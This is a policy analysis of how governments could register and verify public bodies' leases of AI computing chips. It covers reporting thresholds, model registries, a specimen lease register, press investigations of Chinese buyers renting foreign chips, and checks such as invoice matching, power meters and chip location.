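Another approach is to register clusters (groups of machines joined by a fast network). In September 2024 BIS proposed that US companies report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, along with models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have reported every quarter, covering their plans for the following six months. Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the bit length of the operations. The signals unit's 256 chips would be at most about half a percent of that, so they could appear only as an unidentified part of someone else's cluster.

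A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, goes to the other extreme. Governments would have to locate all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 253,000 TPP, and move them into facilities that inspectors monitor. This would cover the hardware in nearly every lease discussed so far, but it would also cover three ordinary eight-chip servers clustered in a hospital.

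California's SB 1047 would have left the records with the providers. Operators of clusters at the 10²⁰ threshold would have had to identify any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. They would have recorded the customer's business purpose, payment details and IP addresses, and kept records of their checks for seven years. With no central list, a thief would have had to break into each provider separately, but the state's attorney general would also have had to know which provider to ask for records. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the frontier AI law he signed a year later doesn't include these requirements.

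### What a model register would miss

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argues that governments should at least know who is building the most capable models. It proposes a registration threshold at or slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Using an unregistered model above the threshold would be illegal, including for public bodies.

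McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turn this idea into a detailed design. In their example, a developer must register a model before releasing it to the public if it meets any of these conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- The training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- The model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when running.
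- The developer used at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has demonstrably made dangerous work in such a field easier.

The largest Llama 3 model falls below the first three thresholds, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations, 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens and 405 billion parameters. The signals unit could therefore download and run it without using a registered model, unless somebody showed that the model met the fourth condition.

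The unit could also train a specialised cyberattack model. At 40% utilisation, its 256 H100s would reach 10²³ operations in less than twelve days. But McKernon and colleagues would require registration only before public release, so a unit that kept the model to itself would never have to register it. They accept that a model can do harm before release. In the long term they want governments to examine models earlier, but they think this would need much more public infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

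Model registers would also record little about customers. McKernon and colleagues mention "major model clients or government contracts", but only in a list of extra items that may be less vital or practical to collect. A government that made this item compulsory would have a partial register of model-access agreements, though a developer selling through a cloud marketplace might not know all its customers.

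A model register could help officials track which models a public body can use. The proposed register would group similar models into families, and a developer would have to file a full registration when a new version exceeds the family's previous best by, for example, 20% in size, training compute or data. If a city's ChatGPT contract gave the family's registration number, an official could see that a more powerful model had replaced the one the city bought.

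The EU's AI Act will instead make many public bodies register their use of high-risk systems, such as software that assesses benefit claims. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027. Entries on policing and migration will go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Renting chips to search old documents would not in itself require an entry.

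### The closest thing to a lease register

Nobody appears to have proposed a register of compute leases in detail. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* comes fairly close. Like Egan and Heim, it recommends that cloud providers report large compute use to regulators, but such reports would not cover most public bodies.

BIS's January 2026 rule on chip exports to China already requires a filing that resembles part of a lease register. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* explains that exporters must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia or six other listed places, or whose ultimate parent is there. A Chinese city that planned to rent the chips could therefore appear on a list in Washington. The list covers only intended users of chips exported under this rule, and Policy Risk does not mention a duty to report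 how many chips each user will rent or for how long.

| Design | Who files | Who may read | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's chip directory | Chip owners, after monitoring from the factory | Governments checking compliance | Research proposal |
| EU data-centre database | Owners and operators | EU and national officials; the public sees totals | In force |
| US quarterly reports | US companies with large clusters or models | BIS | Never finished; President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025 |
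| SB 1047 customer records | Nobody; providers keep them | California's attorney general, on request | Vetoed |
| MIRI's draft treaty | National governments | The treaty's inspectors | Draft that no government has adopted |
| National model registers | Developers | Approved officials; in McKernon and colleagues' version, anyone can check whether a model is registered | Not adopted in this form |
| US lists of remote users | Chip exporters | BIS | In force |

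### Two reports of the same deal

A lease register could borrow a method from the market for derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators had no good record of who owed what to whom under these contracts. The EU responded by requiring both parties to report each contract to a company called a trade repository by the next working day. Both reports carry the same contract number and a standard code for each party. The repositories compare the reports, and the parties have to resolve any differences.

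The provider and the buyer of a compute lease would each report the chip model, the number of chips and the dates. If the provider reported 300 chips and the buyer 256, the registrar would ask both for the contract. A missing report could be more revealing than a mismatch. If a cloud company reported a lease to an army unit but the army did not, the defence ministry might discover that the unit had arranged the lease itself.

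The derivatives system has been expensive and messy. For years a large share of the EU's reports could not be matched, often because the parties had formatted the same facts differently. The United States generally requires a report from only one side. Since 2020 EU banks have filed on behalf of many smaller business customers, which saves those businesses work but removes the independent second report. A lease register could similarly let the provider file for a small town that rents eight chips, but it should require a police force to file for itself.

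The standard codes used for derivatives identify legal entities. A signals unit or a police records branch usually isn't one, so the registrar would also have to issue its own numbers to units.

A government can compel its own public bodies to file, but it usually can't compel a foreign provider to do so. It could, however, forbid those bodies to sign with any provider that refuses to report. Fines would do little to deter a public buyer, since they only move public money around. A finance ministry could instead refuse to pay any compute invoice that lacks a lease number. McKernon and colleagues would apply similar pressure by requiring customers to check that a model is registered.

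The register will miss a lease if neither the buyer nor the provider reports it and the payment looks like a payment for something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking declared uses of compute from looking for undeclared ones. A lease register is mainly useful for checking declared uses.

### A specimen entry

The entry below is an invented illustration. A company owned by a province rents chips for the provincial police.

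| Field | Specimen entry | Who files it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease number | 2027-00418 | The registrar assigns it | Anyone |
| Buyer | Provincial IT Company | Both sides | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |
| Final user | Provincial police, records branch | The buyer | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |
| Provider | Cloud Company A, which owns the chips | Both sides | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |
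| Lease it depends on | None | The provider | Officials |
| Chips | 300 H100s, about 4.75 million TPP | Both sides | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |
| Term | 1 March to 31 May 2027 | Both sides | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |
| Maximum use | 662,400 GPU-hours | The registrar calculates it | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |
| Site | Norway; street address held separately | The provider | Country: officials. Address: inspectors |
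| Declared purpose | Searching old case files | The buyer | Officials now; the public a year after the lease ends |

"Officials" here means the registrar, the auditor and a few named people in the buyer's government. The entry leaves out the price because the number of chips and the term are enough to show the lease's size, and cloud companies have good reason to hide their discounts from rivals.

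The "lease it depends on" field prevents double counting. If a reseller rents 1,000 chips and subleases 300 of them to the police, a register that didn't link the two leases would show 1,300 chips in use instead of 1,000.

The two sides' reports can provide decent evidence of the lease's existence, signatories and size. The evidence of its purpose is weaker because only the buyer reports it. Testing the declared purpose against what the chips do requires checks outside the register.

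### Three leases of 300 chips

Suppose the same police force obtains two more leases of 300 H100s, the second through a reseller and the third in its own name. Each of the three leases is with a different cloud company, and the companies' data centres are not connected. The first company's records name the Provincial IT Company, the second's name the reseller, and only the third's name the police.

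Each lease comes to about 4.75 million TPP, or 40% of the 12 million threshold in the US rule of November 2026. The threshold is used here only for comparison, because the rule counts unconnected data centres separately and would not cover an ordinary provincial police force. No single provider would see a customer close to it. If the leases overlap, the police can use 900 chips totalling about 14.2 million TPP, and only a register that adds leases together by final user would show this.

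The dates also matter. Suppose the second lease runs from 1 April to 30 June and the third from 1 May to 31 July.

| Month in 2027 | Leases running | Chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 300 | 4.7 million |
| April | 2 | 600 | 9.5 million |
| May | 3 | 900 | 14.2 million |
| June | 2 | 600 | 9.5 million |
| July | 1 | 300 | 4.7 million |

The total exceeds 12 million only in May. An official who looked only at the lists for 31 March and 30 June would see 4.7 million and 9.5 million and miss the peak.

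McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or update model entries twice a year. They think quarterly updates would burden developers for little benefit, while yearly ones would let entries go out of date. Half-yearly updates may suit models, which can stay in use for years, but a 90-day lease could begin and end between two of them. The parties to a lease should therefore report when they sign or change it and when it ends.

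The register also needs a rule against splitting a deal into pieces too small to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of a threshold. This would catch a police force that signed ten small leases with one provider, but not one that spread them across ten. A register could keep a running total for each buyer across all providers. Once a hospital's combined leases passed a limit, for example, the hospital would have to report every one of them.

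It is also possible to add too many leases together. Rules for companies usually follow ownership up to the ultimate parent. For public bodies, that would often lead to the state, and almost any large country would be over the threshold. Forty hospitals with 20 H100s each would have a total of 12.7 million TPP, even if no two ever worked on the same job. It makes more sense to stop at the body that decides what the chips run, and to add its leases to another body's only if the two share work. This rule would combine the three police leases but not those of the forty hospitals.

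### Protecting the list

Foreign intelligence services and saboteurs would have reason to steal a complete lease register. It could show which army units had recently acquired a lot of compute and where the servers were. McKernon and colleagues list hardware locations among the details that could be dangerous to publish. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, restricts access to its database of nuclear material for similar reasons.

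Delaying publication is the simplest protection, but it works only against people who read the public version. A year's delay hides a police operation from its suspects and keeps rivals from learning a cloud company's current customers. The full list still exists during that year and can be stolen, and officials need to see it immediately to correct anything.

A sealed entry offers some protection against theft. Shavit suggests a version of this for records of training runs. The company first gives the inspector only a hash of the record, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash. If the inspector later has reason to check, the company reveals the record inside a secure computing cluster that both sides trust, and the inspector confirms that it matches the hash.

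A signals unit could also file a hash of its lease. If an inspector-general asked for the contract a year later, the unit could not hand over an altered version without being caught. But a matching hash shows only that the document is unchanged, so the unit could have filed a false contract in the first place.

Simple entries are also easy to guess. If a thief knew that a sealed entry contained one of 50 providers, one of 20 chip models, a chip count up to 1,000 and one of 365 start dates, there would be 365 million possible entries. An ordinary computer could calculate all their hashes in minutes and find the match. The unit can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before calculating the hash, and keeping that number secret.

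The main drawback of sealing is that readers can't total the sealed figures. If the police sealed all three leases, the registrar would see only three codes and couldn't tell that they covered 900 chips.

For classified buyers, it would be better to seal the name and leave the amount of compute readable. A small cleared office could give a signals unit a number, say Buyer 4471, and the unit's providers would report under that number. The registrar could then see that Buyer 4471 had 14.2 million TPP in May and ask the cleared office to look into it. An inspector-general would need access to the office's list matching numbers to buyers, because the office could hide a unit's total by giving it three numbers. A sudden jump in May could coincide with a military operation and might reveal it, so the public should see only a yearly total for all classified buyers.

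### Who runs the register

An independent registrar makes it harder for people in power to misuse the register, though it does not make theft much harder. The registrar could be a national audit office that gives ministers only the entries for their own departments and logs who reads what. Like any limit on who can read the register, this does not work if the president controls the audit office.

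McKernon and colleagues would rather have a government agency run a model register, with very little outsourcing. They point to the credit-rating agencies whose judgements contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and to the shortcomings investigators found in Boeing's safety certification, part of which the US aviation regulator had delegated to industry. They also want the government to build its own expertise. These are good arguments against paying a private company to run a lease register, but they don't rule out a public body that answers to parliament instead of the president.

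Governments may also want information from each other's registers. Norway may want to know who uses the chips on its territory, and Australia may want to know what its universities rent there, but neither is likely to hand over its whole register. They could begin by exchanging only the lease numbers for contracts between Norwegian providers and Australian public bodies. If Norway's list included a number missing from Australia's, Australia would know that one of its public bodies had failed to report a lease, and could ask Norway for that entry alone.

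## Finding deals from outside

Two governments can compare lease numbers only if both keep registers and are willing to share them. The United States can't expect such a list from China, and a newspaper has no power to demand one. Journalists, researchers and foreign governments therefore rely on documents that the parties to a deal produced for other reasons, or on people willing to talk.

### Plans, tenders, contracts and use

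A deal can go through four stages: a public body plans to get computing power, invites offers, signs a contract, and uses the service. The deal can stop at any stage. For example, a university may run out of money after inviting offers, or hardly use an account it has paid for. Press reports often treat evidence of an early stage as evidence of a later one.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
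|---|---|---|
| Tender notice | A named body wanted a service, sometimes with the chip model and number | Whether it bought anything |
| Award notice | The chosen supplier and often the price | Whether the supplier delivered, and who stands behind a reseller |
| Company filing or investor document | The size, price and term of a contract | The customer's name |
| Planning or power permit | Someone may build a site of a certain size in a certain place | Whether any chips arrive, and who rents them |
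| Customs record | Servers crossed a border, sometimes with the importer's name | Where they went next and who uses them |
| Satellite image | A building exists and has a certain amount of cooling equipment | The chips inside and the tenants |
| Job advertisement | An employer has certain equipment, or expects to | How much, and whether it is rented |
| Leak or insider | Potentially the whole deal | Whether the source is right, and why they are talking |

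Permits, customs records and satellite images are best for finding large new sites. A data centre with 20,000 H100s needs about 20 megawatts by the rule of thumb used for site registers, and an analyst can see the cooling equipment for that load from above. The hypothetical signals unit's 256 chips would need about a quarter of a megawatt and fill a few racks in an existing building. The lease would need no permit or shipment, and nothing visible would change when it ended. Investigators looking for a deal of that size have to rely on documents and what people tell them.

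### Eleven buyers in Chinese tender documents

In August 2024 Reuters reported that state-linked Chinese bodies were using foreign clouds to get chips and models they could not otherwise obtain. It identified 11 such bodies by reviewing more than 50 tender documents posted on public Chinese databases over the previous year. Four of them named Amazon Web Services (AWS) but went through Chinese intermediaries, according to the main Reuters story, carried by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Renting the chips this way did not break US rules at the time.

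Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* details each case. Six of the cases show how much the evidence varied.

| Buyer | What it sought | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | An AWS account with A100 and H100 servers, for 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) | A purchase through a named reseller |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on a server with eight A100s, for 196,000 yuan | A purchase from a named seller |
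| Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) | 500 servers with eight A100s each | An award to a company in Hefei; cloud provider unknown |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | An award to a named supplier |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS services, for 184,000 yuan | A tender; the lab says it did not buy |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | A tender only |

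The reporters found a stated purchase or an award for eight of the 11. They could not establish whether the other three, Zhejiang Lab, the coal institute and the state-owned car maker Changan, had bought anything.

Most of the purchases were small. The Southern University of Science and Technology bought about 23,000 GPU-hours at roughly $1.20 each. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens, which the signals unit could process in less than half an hour at the rate estimated earlier.

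The list also includes a vocational college in Fujian that paid 85,000 yuan, or about $11,900, for an account with access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s. At $1.20 per GPU-hour, that would have rented 4,000 chips for only two and a half hours, but someone compiling a database could easily record the deal as a lease of 4,000 chips. AWS said that nearly all of the tender was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. Outsiders can't verify this because only the bill would show what the college used, and they don't have it.

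The USTC institute's request was much larger than the others and the hardest to trace. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so 4,000 of them total almost 20 million, well above the 12 million threshold in the US rule of November 2026. The contract went to Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management, and the award document did not name a cloud provider. The company may have rented the chips abroad, or it may have had them in China, in which case no foreign cloud was involved.

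The documents gave better evidence about access to models. A state-backed centre for chip-design software said it had spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3. Anthropic told Reuters that it did not allow customers in China to use Claude, so the centre appeared to have published evidence that it broke the supplier's terms.

These deals were hidden more from the suppliers and the US government than from Beijing. The notices were in public Chinese databases, so the central government could have read them all, though it may not have done so.

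### A plan for 115,000 chips

Local approvals can reveal a project before any chips are installed. In July 2025 Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to report that Chinese firms intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in some three dozen data centres in the western deserts. Most of the chips were to go to a single compound in Xinjiang.

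According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024. By June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing. The reporters also confirmed the existence of one building site on the outskirts of Yiwu County in Xinjiang.

A developer seeking approval has good reason to describe its project in detail and some reason to exaggerate it. The Decoder notes that the project documents did not explain how the companies would get H100s or H200s, which the United States had barred from export to China. Bloomberg found no evidence that anyone had acquired them.

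The evidence therefore showed construction or a tender for seven projects and only a plan for the rest. The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports the lack of evidence for the chips directly below the headline. A researcher who collected only headlines would have missed this and recorded the chips as secured.

### The Chinese army's shopping lists

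China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes records of many of its unclassified purchases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied these records since at least 2021, when it reported on 343 AI-related award notices from April to November 2020. It put the underlying data online as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

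McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used a much larger collection of 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. They compiled it in four steps:

1. They searched a larger body of military procurement documents for AI-related Chinese keywords.
2. They sorted the results with a second set of keywords, applied to the project titles.
3. A language model separately judged whether each notice fitted their definition of AI-related.
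4. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed, and a person decided the rest.

The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. About three-quarters of the notices, 2,090, gave a price, and those contracts totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives 16%, apparently by mistake).

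None of these figures measures how much compute the army rents, because the definition also covers drones, virtual reality and data labelling, and the title keywords include "server" and "data". The collection would probably include a lease of GPU servers, but along with many other things.

Award notices are more useful for identifying suppliers. Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* counts 14 public defence contracts that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won in 2023 and 2024 for AI-related systems. A foreign university considering joint research with it could learn this without access to secret information.

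Researchers can learn more about what the army wants from its requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Some were for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and others were for systems built on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Several ocean-monitoring projects also needed storage and computing resources. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting.

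Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests do not show whether the army ever used the results. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests also does not give the success rate, because one project can produce several notices before the award, and the army may announce some requests publicly but not the winner.

### How far the evidence reached for one lease

Tencent's reported lease in Osaka is documented at more stages than most. The earliest evidence, a 2025 filing by the Japanese operator Datasection, did not name the customer. The Financial Times identified the customer as Tencent in December 2025, and the Russian technology site ServerNews relayed that report in *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*.

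In July 2025 Datasection signed a $406 million contract with a customer it described as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 B200 chips. Over three years those chips provide about 131 million GPU-hours, so the contract works out at $3.09 per GPU-hour, which matches the price in the filing. The filing is strong evidence of the deal's size because a listed company can be punished for misleading its investors.

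**Delivery.** The equipment reached Japan in August.

**Customer.** People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the customer was Tencent and that a Tokyo company, NowNaw, acted as intermediary. Datasection confirmed only that it had a "large customer", so the identification of Tencent rests on anonymous sources.

**Use.** The newspaper reported that Tencent was the only user of the chips in Osaka. What Tencent does with them is not public.

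Datasection then made a second deal, worth about $800 million, for a site in Sydney with B300 chips, which Tencent was also expected to use. The first 10,000 chips would have a combined TPP of 540 million, 45 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Datasection can reportedly end the contracts if the United States changes its rules on Chinese customers, so a signed contract can also be a poor guide to what a customer will be using a year later.

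### The leases reported in 2026

There is less evidence for Tencent's larger lease, of about 100,000 chips from Oracle. The Financial Times reported it on 30 September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its account in the Straits Times, *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Tencent reportedly agreed to the lease earlier that year, so it may have been secret for months.

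Tom's Hardware also covered the lease but relied on the same Financial Times report, so the three articles share one set of sources and count as one piece of evidence. That evidence points to a signed contract, but there is no evidence yet that Tencent has used the chips.

Moonshot's talks in Europe had not reached that stage. CNBC reported on them in November 2026, and Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) sets out which of its four unnamed sources made each claim. Three said that Moonshot wanted systems from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Only one mentioned clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Two thought the main purpose was to serve users, while a third also knew of interest in training. No source said that Moonshot had closed a deal.

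One source described a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Operators and their lenders wanted protection in case the United States banned such leases. According to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*, Moonshot, Nvidia and the White House did not respond to CNBC.

The US government had already accused Moonshot of using such chips elsewhere. Chiacu reported for Reuters that on 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the senior White House technology official, wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". This is a claim about actual use, although Kratsios was less certain about the purpose. A government can draw on intercepted messages and export records that outsiders never see, which may make its claims better informed but also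 makes them harder to check.

An investigator who found the Thai servers might still have underestimated Moonshot's capacity. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* relays a report in The Information that the company combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing its Kimi K3 model. As with the three police leases, an investigator would have to add up separate contracts, but in this case no register lists them.

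Documents written for investors can reveal a deal before it is signed. In April 2025 Bloomberg saw documents in which Nscale expected a $2 billion contract with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for chips in Norway. ByteDance acknowledged only discussions, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*. By 2026 Nscale had reportedly made an agreement with ByteDance, so the plan seems to have led to a contract, although the terms may have changed.

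### What outsiders miss

All these methods are better at finding publicly documented deals. A keyword search will readily find a university tender that names the A100 but can easily miss one that asks for "computing services". Classified purchases are missing altogether, so McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their collection is representative. A country that publishes more notices will also appear to have more deals.

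Investigators also choose where to look. Most of the cases here have Chinese buyers because American export controls made those buyers newsworthy. Nobody seems to have run a comparable search for Brazilian police forces or French regiments, so the lack of findings about them is not evidence that they rent nothing.

Investigators with two separate sources can estimate how many deals they are missing. Suppose they find 40 leases in a country's tender notices and 30 in a leaked set of invoices, with 12 leases in both. The notices contain 12 of the 30 invoiced leases, or 40%. If the notices also contain 40% of all leases, the total is about 100, and the investigators have found 58 of them.

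The calculation assumes that appearing in one source does not make a lease more likely to appear in the other. But large leases are probably more likely to appear in both, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any classified lease that could never appear in either source.

Evidence can also disappear. Probasco and colleagues write that the army's requests are no longer accessible online. For that reason, and because the material is sensitive, they quote from the requests without citing individual ones. They do not explain why the requests disappeared. China may have removed them because researchers were using them, or the website may delete old notices. Either way, readers cannot check the quotations against the originals, whereas they could with the 2020 award data. Researchers can reduce the damage by saving each notice when they find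 it and giving a copy to another institution.

The army still publishes procurement notices. In February 2026, a notice on its procurement platform announced a one-year ban on a 266-person IT company for falsifying its bid documents, according to QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026). A genuine procurement record can therefore contain false information.

### When a finding changes conduct

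After Reuters contacted Amazon in 2024, the company edited dozens of its Chinese-language posts to warn readers that its cloud regions in China did not offer every service. It also removed several advertising posts without giving a reason, including one that named a Chinese games company as a user of Claude. Amazon seems to have changed its marketing in response to Reuters, but there is no public evidence that it closed any of the accounts.

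The investigation's effect on US policy is less clear. The Commerce Department had proposed customer checks in January 2024, and members of Congress had introduced a bill on remote access that April, months before the story appeared. The story gave the bill's supporters concrete examples, and the House passed the bill a few weeks later, in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The Remote Access Security Act that the House passed in January 2026 was a second attempt.

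The November 2026 rule took effect seven weeks after the report on Tencent and Oracle and about two weeks after the one on Moonshot. Agencies rarely write an export rule in two weeks, so the Moonshot report is unlikely to have prompted it. Years of earlier coverage may well have contributed to the rule.

Nvidia has also tightened its terms. It has more than halved its list of authorised Asian buyers and now requires Southeast Asian providers to use its tracking software if they want to become official cloud partners, Tom's Hardware reports. It told partners verbally about its limit on Chinese business and left existing leases unchanged. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, it is unclear whether the company had planned these changes or was reacting to scrutiny, which by then stemmed from an alleged espionage scandal as well as press reports on leases.

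Press reports had a much clearer effect in the Unit 8200 case, where Microsoft opened a review within days and later disabled services. The Guardian had named both the supplier and the customer, Microsoft could check the allegation against its own records, and its terms of service allowed it to act. In the USTC case, reporters knew the customer and the request for 4,000 chips, but not the cloud provider. If the award notice had named the provider, they could have asked it whether it was renting 500 servers to a customer in Hefei.

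## Checking declared leases against the hardware

If Reuters had identified the provider of the 500 servers sought in Hefei, it could have asked the company about them, but it would have had to trust the answer. A government with a lease register has the same problem when a provider and a buyer agree to give the same false account, so it needs evidence that is not fully under their control.

Most of the checks test what Baker and colleagues call declared uses. Some involve only comparing invoices, while others depend on equipment that has not been built.

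| Check | What it can establish | Whom an inspector must trust | Does it work in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching records | Both sides report the same buyer, chips and dates | At least one of the two sides | Yes |
| Accounting for chip time | Whether declared uses fill a site's capacity | Whoever counts the chips and keeps the usage logs | Yes, if the provider is honest |
| Power readings | Whether servers worked roughly as much as declared | Whoever installs and reads the meters | Yes, for rough totals |
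| Site visit | How many chips are there that day | The inspectors | Yes |
| Location report | A chip is close to where it should be | The chip's maker and whoever times its replies | Only just, on some chips |
| Attestation | A chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | The chip's maker | Yes, on Nvidia's newer chips |
| Recorded network traffic | Data shown to an inspector later is what crossed the cable | No shared device, but somebody must guard every other way out | No, it is a design |

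Baker and colleagues have in mind a state that is determined to cheat and uses thousands of chips for months. A provincial police force with 300 rented chips is much less capable. It can't redesign an Nvidia processor, and it probably can't get a provider's staff to falsify records for long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even treaty inspectors should aim for equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because nobody can make equipment impossible to tamper with. That standard seems sufficient for a government checking its own provinces.

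### Invoices and payments

The police lease in the specimen register entry covers 300 H100s for three months, or at most 662,400 GPU-hours. The registrar already has a report from each side, and can also ask for the invoices and compare them with what the province's bank paid out. At $2.80 per GPU-hour, the lease should cost about $1.85 million. If the province paid the provider $3.7 million, the registrar would have good reason to ask whether the police rented twice as many chips, newer ones, or something else.

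This check needs no new technology, but it fails if both sides lie consistently. For example, they could report 300 chips, use 500, and describe the payment for the other 200 as software support.

### A month of chip time

The provider's other customers make that lie harder to sustain, because a data centre has a fixed number of chips and each can run for at most 24 hours a day. Suppose a site has 1,024 H100s and an inspector adds up all the work they did in a 30-day month.

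| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (1,024 chips × 24 hours × 30 days) | 737,280 |
| Declared leases | 610,000 |
| The owner's own work | 70,000 |
| Idle time and repair | 40,000 |
| Unexplained | 17,280 |

The unexplained hours could come from 24 chips running all month, 720 chips running for one day, or the whole site running for just under 17 hours. Twenty-four H100s have a combined TPP of about 0.38 million, while 720 have 11.4 million, just short of the US threshold of 12 million. The inspector therefore needs daily totals as well as monthly ones.

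A gap of 2.3% could also result from a mistake. A 3% error in the lease figure would be 18,300 hours, more than the gap itself. Providers bill by the hour, so their lease figures should be more accurate than that, but an owner can be vague about idle time and repairs.

The inspector can check the repair claim against a published failure rate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the site should have had about 15 failures in the month. If the owner attributes 30,000 of the 40,000 hours to repairs, each failure took an average of 2,000 GPU-hours out of use, equivalent to an eight-chip server being down for more than ten days. Spare parts can take that long to arrive, but the inspector should ask to see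 the repair records.

A provider could also hide work inside a declared lease. If a customer rents 256 chips and leaves them idle at weekends, the provider could let someone else use them. Over eight weekend days that would come to 49,152 GPU-hours, nearly three times the gap in the example, and the monthly account would still balance. To catch this, the inspector has to compare the hours each customer reserved with the hours its own jobs ran.

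That comparison depends on usage logs, which the provider normally keeps. H100s count their own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes these counters as weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. The survey cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to get them into enough data centres.

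### Meters and visits

A power meter gives the inspector a reading that does not come from the provider's software. By the rule of thumb used for site registers, the 1,024 chips need about a megawatt, so 24 of them need about 24 kilowatts, a difference that an ordinary meter can measure. It is harder to know what the reading should have been, since idle chips draw power too and cooling takes more electricity in hot weather. Meters on individual servers are more useful. If the owner lists three servers as switched off and each is drawing several kilowatts, hot weather cannot explain the readings.

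Baker and colleagues would combine such sensors with spot checks on the work. Inspectors would take a small part of a declared job, run it again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the result and the amount of computing it needed. If the declared jobs together explained all the power the site drew, the site could be running little else. The method has two unsolved problems. Researchers can't yet predict accurately enough how much power a given job should draw, and a cheating customer might write code that passes a partial re-run but does something different in the rest of the job.

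Site visits are much simpler. At the example site, inspectors would count 128 eight-chip servers, open a few at random and compare the serial numbers with purchase records or a chip register. They might also find a 129th server, which any account based on 1,024 chips would have missed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, but says it is labour-intensive and can't monitor a site continuously. An operator with two sites could move servers between them before each visit, unless inspectors recorded the serial numbers or visited both sites on the same day.

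To find out who is using the chips, inspectors could ask the provider to show who each server is currently assigned to. They could then ask the police to start a small test job, and watch which machines respond.

### Where the chips are

Between visits, delay-based location checking can help show that nobody has moved a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 600 km away, or about 400 km if the signal travels through glass fibre, where light is slower. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer.

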